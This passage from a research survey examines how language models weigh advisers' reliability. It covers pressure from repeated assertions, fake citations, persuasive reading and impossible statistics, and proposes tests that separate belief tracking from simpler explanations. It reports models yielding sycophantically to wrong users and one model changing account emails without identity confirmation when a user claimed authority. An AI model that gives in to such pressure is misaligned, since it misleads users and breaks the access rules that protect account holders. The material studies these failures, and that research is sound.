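Their remedy is a program that keeps an explicit estimate of the adviser, λ, between 0 and 1. One call to the model extracts the suggested action. A separate call, which doesn't include the adviser's message, gives that action a value *v* from −1 to 1. The program treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of such advice from a benevolent adviser and (1 − v)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one, applies Bayes' rule, and moves λ part of the way to the result:

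λ → λ + α|v| × (posterior − λ)

With α = 0.5 and λ starting at 0.5, a suggestion worth −0.5 gives a posterior of 0.25 and lowers λ to about 0.44. A third call chooses an action without any advice. If that action differs from the adviser's, the program takes the adviser's only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. As in the truck example, the program judges the adviser by the content of the advice, without needing outcome data.

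This raised success under misleading advice by 36 percentage points on average, twice as much as a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative did. But it lowered success under helpful advice by 17 points, and the formula explains much of that drop. After one suggestion with score v, λ is at most 0.5 + 0.25v². If τ is 0.7, the adviser can overrule the model only when v is about 0.9 or more, so the program mostly ignores advice in single-choice tasks.

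The program also doesn't distinguish dishonesty from incompetence. A well-meaning adviser with a bad idea loses as much standing as a saboteur with the same idea, and so does an expert whose correct suggestion the model fails to interpret correctly. This may not matter much when deciding whether to follow the current suggestion, but it matters for what to do next, because an honest adviser who made a mistake can be corrected, whereas a saboteur will find another way to mislead.

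## Shifts caused by pressure and accumulated text

A counterpart can change what a model says without giving it any new information. Suppose the warehouse adviser writes that the supplier has cancelled Thursday's truck. The model had put the probability of a cancellation at 0.20, and the adviser is three times as likely to write this if it is true as if it is false. The odds of a cancellation rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 0.43, so the model replies that the truck will probably still come. The adviser then repeats the sentence twice.

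The repeats should add almost no evidence, because people who are wrong also repeat themselves. If 95% of advisers who are right and 80% of those who are wrong would insist when doubted, the first repeat has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises the probability only to 0.47. A model that treats the three messages as independent reports multiplies the odds by 27, arrives at 0.87, and comes to agree that the truck isn't coming.

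The same agreement could have other causes. If three colleagues had each phoned the supplier, their reports would have justified 0.87. Or the model's estimate might still be 0.43, and it might agree only because its training rewarded agreement. Researchers call excessive agreement with a user *sycophancy*, such as the bias in BayesBench towards the people telling their stories. We can't tell which of these happened from the answer alone. Knowing the truth about the truck wouldn't settle it either, since an adviser who merely insists is sometimes right. Refusing to change an estimate isn't a safe alternative, as the models that held on to their early guesses showed.

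### Giving in to right and wrong users

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, compared how often models give in to users who are right and to users who are wrong. They tested seven models on exam questions that each model had answered the same way four times. A simulated user pushed for a wrong answer when the model's was correct, and for the correct answer when the model's was wrong. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook, or repeated "No, the answer is ..." up to five times, but never gave an argument.

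Let H be the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong. Basta and colleagues calculate two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. The sensitivity, d′, is zero if the model gives in equally often to users who are right and users who are wrong. The bias, c, is negative if the model gives in readily and positive if it is reluctant. Under repetition, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 83% of users who were right and 25% of those who were wrong. The z values are 0.94 and −0.68, so d′ is about 1.6 and c about −0.1.

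| Model | Repetition, user wrong | Repetition, user right | d′ | Citation, user wrong | Citation, user right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 21% | 83% | 1.7 | 14% | 70% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25% | 83% | 1.6 | 14% | 67% | 1.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69% | 92% | 0.9 | 78% | 86% | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 69% | 91% | 0.8 | 81% | 91% | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 89% | 0.4 | 74% | 86% | 0.4 |
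| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93% | 96% | 0.2 | 97% | 93% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | unreliable | 96% | 98% | unreliable |

GPT-6 Luna gave in to repetition 82.6% of the time when the user was right and 24.7% of the time when the user was wrong, so seeing it give in multiplies the odds that the user was right by 3.3. Seeing DeepSeek give in hardly changes those odds, because it gave in about as often whether the user was right or wrong. DeepSeek would still look excellent in a test that included only users who were right, because it corrected 96% of its mistakes.

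The pressure itself caused most of these changes. When the user only asked for a double-check, no model abandoned more than 21% of its correct answers, and Llama abandoned 4%.

GPT-6 Luna gave in more often to repetition than to plain disagreement. The rate rose from 4% to 25% when the user was wrong and from 46% to 83% when the user was right. The model's sensitivity stayed at about 1.6 while its bias fell from 0.9 to −0.1, so it agreed more often but was no better at telling good corrections from bad ones. This is roughly the effect an uninformative message would have. The two conditions also differed in wording and number of turns, so repetition alone may not explain the change.

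Models seldom seem to add up repeats as in the truck example. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and correctness, a model was most likely to give in at the first push. This is partly because later turns include only the conversations in which the model had already resisted. Even so, much of the problem seems to be that models give too much weight to the first bare assertion.

Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This is odd, because the cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real titles should have done better with citations than without. DeepSeek gave in slightly more often when the books were invented.

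A model can have a high d′ without being able to recognise a valid correction, because it may be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a user's assertion has a likelihood ratio of 3 and contradicts an answer the model is 95% sure of. The probability that the user is right rises from 0.05 to 0.14, so the model should keep its answer. If the model is only 60% sure, and the user's answer is the only alternative, the same assertion raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.67, so the model should switch. A model that is less sure when it is wrong would therefore give in more often to users who are right, without judging the users at all. This is proper updating, but it depends on how reliably the model is less sure of its wrong answers, and Basta and colleagues present d′ only as a measure on the questions they used.

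Their attempt to fix the problem with instructions mostly made models less likely to change their answers. They told three models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up when re-checked. Among users who claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 1% of those who were wrong, down from 7%, but also to only 32% of those who were right, down from 61%. Sensitivity improved reliably only in Llama, which had been giving in to nearly everyone.

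Whether a model gave in to pressure when answering questions did not predict whether it would do so when taking actions. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 36% of the conversations where an unconfirmed user claimed authority, and in 5% or fewer under other kinds of pressure. Unlike the exam questions, this task had a clear rule and a trusted report of whether its condition was met. A model may therefore agree with an adviser about a truck but still refuse to release a shipment on the adviser's word, if someone has told it what proof to ask for.

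### What the user adds beyond an opinion

A user's opinion is evidence, so a model should usually move towards it somewhat. To test how much of this movement is due to the opinion being the user's, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) attributed the same opinion to somebody else. Models estimated how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether people in a given country would accept it. One version of the prompt contained only evidence, a second added that a person with a common first name believed in a particular outcome, and a third replaced that name with "I".

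The difference in log-odds between the last two versions measures the user's extra influence. It was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. A shift of 0.07 would raise a probability of 0.43 to 0.45, and a shift of 1.16 would raise it to 0.71. The stranger's opinion shifted GPT-4o mini by 0.32, four times the user's extra influence. A test that compared only the first and third versions would have counted both shifts as sycophancy.

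The user's extra influence is unjustified only if the user knows no more than the stranger. That assumption is reasonable for these prompts, which gave no information about either person. Outside these experiments, users often know more than a stranger about the situation they describe, and a model may have learned this from ordinary text.

Atwell and colleagues also ask whether the user's opinion takes the model further from Bayes' rule. Like Imran and colleagues, they judge a model by its own prior and likelihoods. In their study, the model gives these as percentages. Suppose they imply a posterior of 0.67 and the model gives 0.58. If the user's opinion moves the model's answer to 0.66, the error shrinks, although the model has not used the evidence any better. They found that the opinion usually reduced the error when the model had updated too little and increased it when the model had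 updated too much.

The second half of that finding is partly arithmetic, because Atwell and colleagues looked at cases where the estimate was already too high and the user's opinion pushed it higher, which can only increase the error. Their reference posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, even though they describe that opinion as evidence. The comparison with the stranger is the more informative measure.

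Training can shift this influence from one speaker to another without removing it. After Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama on its own most Bayesian answers, the extra influence of a user's opinion over a stranger's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the stranger's opinion, which had almost no effect before, now moved the model by 0.66, so the total effect of the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

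### Debate, reading and research

Those experiments used a sentence or a few turns of pressure. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* tested the effect of much more text. In one part, a model gave its views on moral dilemmas and on requests that some models refuse. It then debated another model for several rounds, or the other model tried to persuade it, before it answered again. In the other part, a model answered political survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words or doing its own research on the web. The researchers measured behaviour with tasks in which the model's choice of tool or action implied a position.

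| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated view | Reading: behaviour | Research: stated view | Research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 41% | 14% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 40% | 18% | 18% | 11% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 24% | 12% | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 18% | 7% | 16% | 5% | 11% |

The figures show how often the view or the behaviour changed, but not whether the change was justified. A debate can contain an argument that ought to change somebody's mind. Three further results are relevant to this question.

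GPT-5 changed its stated view in 73% of cases when the persuader relied on facts, 66% when the persuader appealed to empathy, 64% when it cited high-status supporters and 63% when it appealed to what others think or expect. If facts had been the main cause of the changes, the other methods should have done much worse. But another person's perspective can be a real reason in a moral dilemma, and wide agreement can be weak evidence, so we can't assume that all the changes that followed those other methods were unjustified.

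Reading a political text generally moved models towards its politics, whichever side it was on. A Bayesian should be wary of such texts, because someone who writes a book to defend a position will include good arguments for it whether or not the position is right. The book's persuasiveness therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Only a fact or argument that the reader hadn't already taken into account should change their beliefs much, and many of these arguments were probably in the models' training data.

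The researchers also redacted the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Even with 200 sentences redacted, Grok 4 still changed its view in about 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. But when Grok was given only the relevant sentences, ten were enough to change its view in 77% of cases, and 200 in 90%, so either part of the text could produce most of the shift. The redacted books also still contained general arguments, such as ones about the proper role of government, that bear on many political questions. The test used three conservative books and ten topics, so small differences mean little.

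Over ten rounds of persuasion, most of the change in the model's stated views came early, while its behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Someone who asked the model for its views after two rounds and again after ten might wrongly conclude that it had settled.

#### More text about a person

A longer record might at least improve a model's picture of its counterpart. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and kept the data from 54 of them. Models read the interviews and had to infer a person's current beliefs, such as whether more accurate technology would make that person more favourable to cameras. They also had to predict how the person's views would change in a new situation, for instance if the operator kept footage for only two days.

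With five question-and-answer pairs from the interview, accuracy was 71.1% on current beliefs and 66.2% on changes. Longer extracts raised accuracy on current beliefs by up to 5.2 percentage points, although the uncertainty was large and no single comparison was significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy on changes never moved by more than one point. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 85% of the time on both tasks, so there was room for improvement.

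The models did use the interviews. GPT-4o predicted changes correctly 63% of the time with the right person's interview, 39% with somebody else's and 40% with none. It was weakest at judging whether a person would change at all, which it got right only 49% of the time on healthcare. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. The other models also tended to predict too little change, including Llama 3.3 70B, which gave in to almost everyone in Basta's experiment, so a model that gives in easily can still underestimate how much people change.

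A warehouse model might learn from a month of chat that the adviser expects delays on one route, but still be unable to predict what would change the adviser's mind. That prediction requires information about which facts the adviser's view depends on. Li and colleagues found that removing or moving the few most revealing answers did more damage than replacing later, less revealing ones with unrelated text.

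### Statistics that nobody checks

Text can also influence a model by looking like careful work. In Pradhan and Goley's *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four sources in a workplace chat give different estimates of a quantity, and the model has to give its own. In one example, an analyst who sampled 2,400 customers reports that 75% stay, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, but a sample of that size should give roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need about eight million customers.

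When Pradhan and Goley showed six models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They missed most of the errors in a marketing example, which required specialist knowledge, and GPT-5.4 also missed most of those in a public health example. The review prompt also led every model to criticise valid claims, so criticism is evidence that a model found the flaw only if it names that specific flaw.

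In the chat, Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model says 60%, the model's estimate is 22/33 of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure, so the influence is 0.67. When the analyst alone disagreed with the rest, the influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of the method had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones. Irrelevant technical jargon had little effect, so the models were not accepting everything that sounded scientific.

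A careful reader would treat the impossible interval as a reason to trust the analyst less. In the customer example, the written reasoning contained doubts about the interval in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the model, but roughly half to three-quarters of those cases still ended in an endorsement of the analyst. In two open models, linear probes distinguished valid from impossible statistics when the claim appeared alone, but did no better than chance when it was one of four. The information may still have been present in a form the probes couldn't detect.

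Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that this produced general scepticism rather than better judgement. This fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 well, where the analyst's influence fell by 0.45 with impossible statistics and by 0.30 with valid ones. It fits GPT-5.4 less well, where the drops were 0.22 and 0.04. For two of the open models, the checklist raised the analyst's influence with both kinds of statistics. In any case, a checklist that names the errors in advance isn't a practical defence.

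### When deferring is the right response

Now suppose the model puts the probability that the truck has arrived at 0.20, and the user is standing in the yard. If people in that position report correctly 99% of the time, the user's "it's here" has a likelihood ratio of 99 and raises the probability to 0.96. The model should change its answer at once, and would be right to do so even if the user turned out to be looking at another company's truck. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the general point that whether a revision is justified depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer is correct.

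They argue that models give in to a user's false claims mostly as a by-product of a useful habit of revising answers in light of the context. They added wrong answers to exam questions and varied who endorsed those answers. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. This would be unexpected if the models had only a tendency to please the user. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which agrees with Atwell's result.

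Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's false claim had about the same effect as before. This is good evidence against flattery aimed at the person reading the answer, but weaker evidence against sycophancy as a trained habit. A model that learned to agree when users were rating its answers might keep agreeing when they aren't.

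A model that resists users' suggestions can also resist credible sources. On questions where the suggested answer was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so much of its apparent independence was a general reluctance to change its answer.

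Giving in to users and heeding reliable sources also depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported giving in to users. The models then gave in less, but reliable sources also influenced them less, even when those sources would have corrected a mistake. The models learned new labels from examples as well as before. When the researchers repeated the selection using only reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. Because the overlap is only partial, researchers may be able to reduce one tendency without the other.

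To judge a particular case, we need to know how probable the model considered the claim beforehand and what it had reason to believe about the user's access to the facts. We can then replay the exchange with one detail changed. If the user says they are at home and guessing, most of the shift towards "it's here" should disappear. A model that still agrees just as readily is not responding to what the user can see. If a colleague in the yard sends the message instead, the shift should stay the same. Deleting two of three identical messages should make almost no difference, but replacing those two with reports from two other people who looked for themselves should make a large difference.

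## Tests that separate tracking from simpler explanations

By the third week, the warehouse model asks for a second source whenever the adviser warns of a delay. It may have lowered its estimate of the adviser's reliability, but at least four other things could produce the same caution. The model could be copying the wary tone of recent messages, reacting to how the last few answers turned out, following a label such as "trainee" after the adviser's name, or yielding to a colleague who keeps insisting that the adviser is useless. A researcher who uses a probe to read a low estimate from the model's activations faces another problem, because the probe itself may have computed that estimate from outcomes stored there.

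Ordinary transcripts can't separate these explanations. An adviser who is often wrong also apologises, attracts complaints and has a bad recent record, so these explanations all predict growing caution. The tests below change one of these factors at a time.

### Two advisers with different records

Suppose a model reads a log in which adviser A is right in 16 of 20 checked answers and adviser B in 10 of 20. The questions concern an invented warehouse, so the model can't rely on its own knowledge. The prompt states that the log is accurate and that each adviser's hit rate never changes. If every hit rate was equally likely at the start, A's next answer has a (16 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 0.77 chance of being right, and B's has an 11/22 = 0.50 chance.

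Changing the order of the outcomes can distinguish this estimate from one based only on recent outcomes. Suppose A gets 14 of the first 15 answers right but only 2 of the last 5, while B gets 6 of the first 15 and 4 of the last 5. A model that uses only the last five answers rates A at 0.40 and B at 0.80, so it prefers B. If the researcher moves each adviser's last five answers to the start, that preference should change, while a tracker's estimates should stay the same. The statement about fixed hit rates matters here because otherwise A might be getting worse.

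To test for copied tone, the researcher can move the apologies and complaints from after A's mistakes to after some of A's correct answers. The log already records every outcome, so these remarks add no evidence.

Swapping the two names should swap a tracker's two estimates. A job title, however, can be real evidence, so a tracker may start with a higher estimate for a "senior dispatcher", but the title should matter less as the record grows. Suppose the title counts as ten imaginary answers, eight of them right. B's estimate would start at 0.80, fall to 18/30 = 0.60 after the 20 checked answers, and reach 58/110 = 0.53 after 100 answers with 50 right. A model that only follows the label would stay near 0.80.

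Guan's experiment with two river forecasters is the closest published match to this design. Guan varied which name had the better record and used two versions of the log's order. When asked whom they would consult, all six models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time, so names can't explain the preference. GPT-5 did this even though it recalled the better forecaster's score as 14.25 on average instead of 18, so a model can evidently use a record that it reports inaccurately.

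Guan also tested whether the record affected other judgements about the river, such as whether a ford had been deeper before a bridge was built. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5 27B rated these claims 19 to 25 points higher on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster made them. Llama 3.3 70B did not (−1.4 points), although it had favoured the same forecaster on new forecasts. It may have been matching similar questions, or it may have treated forecasting skill as weak evidence about a river's past, so a fairer test of transfer would keep the subject and change the decision, for example from rating a forecast to choosing whether to pay for a check.

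#### Sources that are all wrong

Reversing which source is right on the final question can also mislead if it is the only test. In the reversal test by Zhou and colleagues, two small models' accuracy barely fell when the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer. The models may have ignored the record, or they may have ignored both peers and solved the problem themselves. When both peers gave wrong answers in a second test, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on maths problems fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 86.5% to 32.4%. So the models relied on the peers' answers but gave little weight to the peers' records.

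Responding more strongly to better sources isn't enough to show tracking either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% increased its influence by 1.46 in log-odds for Qwen 3.5 2B and by 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Bayes' rule requires an increase of 5.89. The paper also describes a small transformer trained with equal rewards for following an informative source and a useless one. The useless source gained substantial influence, though less than the informative one. A model can therefore be somewhat sensitive to reliability and still have a general tendency to follow suggestions. Detecting that tendency requires a source that deserves no weight, such as B for yes-or-no claims, provided B's errors are equally common in both directions.

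### Discrediting a source after the fact

New information about how a source came to be right can change how much weight its past answers deserve. Developmental psychologists have used this idea to find out why children trust some speakers more than others. One theory is that children listen more closely to an accurate speaker and so pick up more of what she says next. To rule this out, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, reversed the usual order and showed children the speakers' accuracy last. Forty-two five-year-olds watched two women on a screen disagree about which of two unfamiliar objects was a "Mido". The children then saw one of the women name four familiar objects correctly and the other get them all wrong, calling a baby a "car", for example.

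When the experimenter then asked which object was the Mido, 69% of the children chose the one that the accurate speaker had named. When the speakers were no longer in view, 74% chose it. Greater attention to the accurate speaker can't explain these choices, because the children heard both claims before they knew who was accurate. Of the 29 children who chose her object in the first test, 16 gave her accuracy as the reason.

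The two-adviser test can use the same order. After the 20 checked answers, A claims that the depot closes early on Fridays. The model had put the probability of this at 0.30. If A's errors are equally common in both directions, A's word multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.4, and raises the probability to 0.59. (An unlikely claim also counts very slightly against A, which the figures for A leave out.)

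The log then shows that, before the test, somebody had given A the answers to ten of the questions that A got right. Anyone given the answers would have got those ten right, so they provide no evidence about A's ability. That leaves 6 right answers out of 10, and A's estimated reliability falls to 7/12, or 0.58. A's word now multiplies the odds by only 1.4, so the probability that the depot closes early drops to 0.38. The estimate for B's reliability should stay at 0.50, and the probability of any claim that a delivery record had independently confirmed should not change.

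If the ten come from the first 15 answers, the explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | A before | B before | A after | The depot claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability tracking | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59, then 0.38 |
| Counting all outcomes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 throughout |
| Counting the last five | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.22 throughout |
| Copying tone | Set by the mood of the chat | Same as A | Falls only if the news sounds critical, and B falls too | Moves with the mood |
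| Following a label | Set by A's label | Set by B's label | No change, or a fixed drop if "had help" acts as a label | Moves with A's label |
| Yielding to insistence | Set by who insists | Set by who insists | Falls if someone presses the point, recovers if A protests | Goes to the most insistent speaker |
| Probe doing the inference | Decoded as 0.77 | Decoded as 0.50 | Still decoded as 0.77 | No prediction |

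A tracker and a model that counts all outcomes differ by only 0.03 on A before the news about the answers, but by 0.22 afterwards. A model that leaves out the ten answers and uses the frequency in the remaining outcomes, 0.60, would be almost indistinguishable from a tracker, but it would also have identified which outcomes to count.

Three variations make the result harder to explain away. In the first, the log reveals that A received the same answers *after* the test. The wording and tone hardly change, but A's estimate should stay at 0.77. (The controlled-history pairs of Chu and Huang work on the same principle.)

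The second variation changes how many answers A had in advance. If A had two, the estimate for A should be 15/20, or 0.75. If A had the answers to all 16 questions it got right, the estimate should be 1/6, or 0.17. A model that has only labeled A a "cheat" would show about the same drop in both cases.

In the third, A protests three times that its record speaks for itself. Honest and dishonest advisers would both protest, so the estimate should barely move from 0.58. If the person who keeps the log then explains that the answers belonged to a different test, the estimate should return to 0.77. The researcher needs both messages because a model that resists changing its estimate for any reason would also ignore the protest. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions to resist a user's opinion also made models less likely to follow credible sources. Across the frontier models they tested,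 the drop in following users and the drop in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

The order of events rules out fewer explanations for a language model than for a child, because the model can reread the claim after learning about the answers. The model may also have already accepted the claim in a reply, and models tend to stick with such replies. Researchers should therefore ask about A's next answer and the depot separately. If the model's confidence in A's next answer falls to 0.58 while its confidence in the depot claim stays at 0.59, it has revised its view of A but not of the claim it accepted on A's word.

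### Whether stated estimates predict decisions

A model could also report 0.58 for A and then rely on A exactly as before. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and a check that catches every error carries a loss of 30. The expected loss from relying on A without checking is about 23 before the news and 42 after it, so the model should start checking A's answers. It should already have been checking B's. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* found that stated views and behaviour can change by different amounts, so a test needs to measure both.

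*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) does this for speakers who give building instructions. Of each speaker's 20 instructions, 12 leave out the number or colour of the blocks. The reading the context suggests is always right for a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but it is right for only 4 of the 12 for Literal Lisa. In one experiment, the model rates its certainty after each attempt. In the other, it gains points for correct structures, loses points for errors, and can ask a question for a small penalty. A model that tracks the two speakers should be less certain about Lisa's instructions than Pia's and ask more questions about them.

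Smolin and Wilder did the fullest study of how stated probabilities relate to decisions. They inferred a single hidden number *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They had nine models judge patients from a US health survey, players in Werewolf games between language models, and the results of social science experiments.

For each case, three of the 16 questions were about how probable something was, each with a different answer format: a number, one of five ranges, or one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 required a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to recommend screening. The remaining 12 covered four levels of caution, each worded in three ways that should lead to the same choice. At one level, the first wording was an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least a third. The second described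 missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the log-odds of a "yes" depend on the log-odds of *z*:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0

The ratio −α/β sets the threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β sets how sharply it switches. Suppose the threshold is one third and *z* is 0.39. The model then says yes 62% of the time with β = 2 and 92% of the time with β = 10. Without a restriction such as β > 0, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of behaviour.

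These constants were fitted on part of the data and tested on new cases. For the strongest models, predicting the decisions from the three probability answers, or the reverse, gave an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

In a harder test, they used the same α and β for every decision and put the instructed threshold τ into the formula:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this on two settings, or two wordings, and predicted the third. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly, and R² was about 0.6 to 0.8. The weaker models' behaviour was much harder to predict. The strongest models' results are evidence against their having learned a separate habit for each type of question.

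GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, also switched its answer from no to yes close to the thresholds in its instructions. Qwen3 32B switched further from the thresholds, and Gemma 3 4B further still. A weaker model can therefore have a fairly consistent estimate without acting on it at the odds it states.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models used information that *z* missed. If, among patients with the same *z*, those a model recommended for screening had the disease more often than the others, then *z* left out information the model used. For the strongest models, this difference was less than 5% of the outcome's overall frequency.

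The study dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers was unreadable. This left Llama 3.1 70B, one of the weaker models, with only 63% of the Werewolf cases, so its scores may overstate its performance. The two GPT-5.6 models kept more than 99% of the cases in every setting.

These results show that a single number can summarise a strong model's answers about a case, but not what changes that number. If each complaint in a transcript made a model more pessimistic about an adviser, its stated probabilities, bets and checks would all shift together and would look perfectly consistent under this method. Researchers could test for this by asking the 16 questions before and after the log reveals that A had the answers. If the model's probability is 0.77, it should accept bets on A's next answer that break even at one half and two thirds, but not one that breaks even at 0.80. If its probability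 is 0.58, it should accept only the bet that breaks even at one half.

### Whether the probe does the inference

A probe that outputs 0.77 for A may have learned to compute that figure itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, explain that if activations preserve all the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough training data. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they used a *control task*, which has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task but random labels.

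The real task was to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

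| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were equally good at the real task, but the large one could also learn almost any labels, so its success reveals much less about the network, an older one called ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

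*Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts the method to quantities that change along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, by shuffling the labels between whole sequences. On the odd-or-even task, control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, close to the 50% baseline, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts information from a network by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, so by Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should be able to learn those labels from any representations.

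Control tasks have a more specific weakness when they are used to test reliability tracking. Giving each adviser's name a random reliability would expose a probe that memorises names, but not one that counts right answers. A counting probe would fail on the random labels and do well on the real ones, so it would look highly selective. A linear probe can add up 16 right answers, since that takes only a weighted sum. One remedy is the raw-history baseline that Sobotka and colleagues used in repeated games. Another is to train a second probe to read A's score on an arbitrary half of the questions, a number of little use to the language model. If that probe does equally well, the activations probably contain the separate outcomes, and the first probe may be adding them up.

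A researcher can also train the probe only on logs without news that A had the answers, then test it on logs with that news. A probe that adds up outcomes would still read about 0.77 after the news, because the outcomes in the log haven't changed. If the trained probe reads 0.58 instead, but stays at 0.77 when A got the answers after the test, the language model has probably done the inference, because the probe's training didn't show what having the answers implies. If the reading doesn't fall, either the model hasn't updated or the probe is reading something else.

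### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even an accurate, selective probe may read information the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's activations are two numbers, *x* and *y*. A's reliability determines *y* exactly, but the part of the network that produces the reply multiplies *y* by zero. A probe could then read A's reliability perfectly from *y*, even though changing *y* would never change a reply. Real networks can show a similar pattern, as Tsvilodub and colleagues found in the upper layers of their flight model.

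In the two-adviser test, a researcher could save the activation pattern associated with a reliability of 0.77 and insert it after the model has read in the log that A had the answers. If the model uses this estimate, it should stop checking A's answers and accept the depot claim again, while treating B as before. If the model also trusts B more, the pattern may instead represent general confidence or a friendly mood. A random vector of the same size should have neither effect.

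An edit that has no effect is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the estimate, because the edit may have missed part of the estimate. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no effect when they changed one position in one layer. They had to edit 33 consecutive positions across eight layers to change the recommendations of a model that did use its beliefs.

### Access and standards of belief

Most of these tests require only writing prompts and reading replies, so researchers can run them on models whose developers keep the activations private.

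| Test | Needs activations | Standard it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping records or names, reordering, discrediting A | No | Replies vary with the evidence roughly as a Bayesian's would |
| Predicting bets and checks from stated estimates | No | A single estimate explains what the model says and does |
| Probe with control tasks and a raw-history baseline | Yes | An internal state is accurate |
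| The same probe on advice about a new subject | Yes | The state has one form across subjects |
| Inserting a different estimate | Yes | The model uses the state |

The last three rows correspond to three of the four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for belief. Researchers can apply the fourth, coherence, to stated estimates without access to activations.

A model could pass every test in the table while only predicting what happens next in a story about two advisers. The strictest standard requires the model's estimate to track the truth about the adviser. To test this, a researcher could present the same log once as the warehouse's real records and once as a scene from a play. The model then has to decide, outside the log, whether to pay for a check on a real delivery that A has advised on. It should use A's record if the log is real, but not if the log is from a play and the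 real A only shares the character's name.
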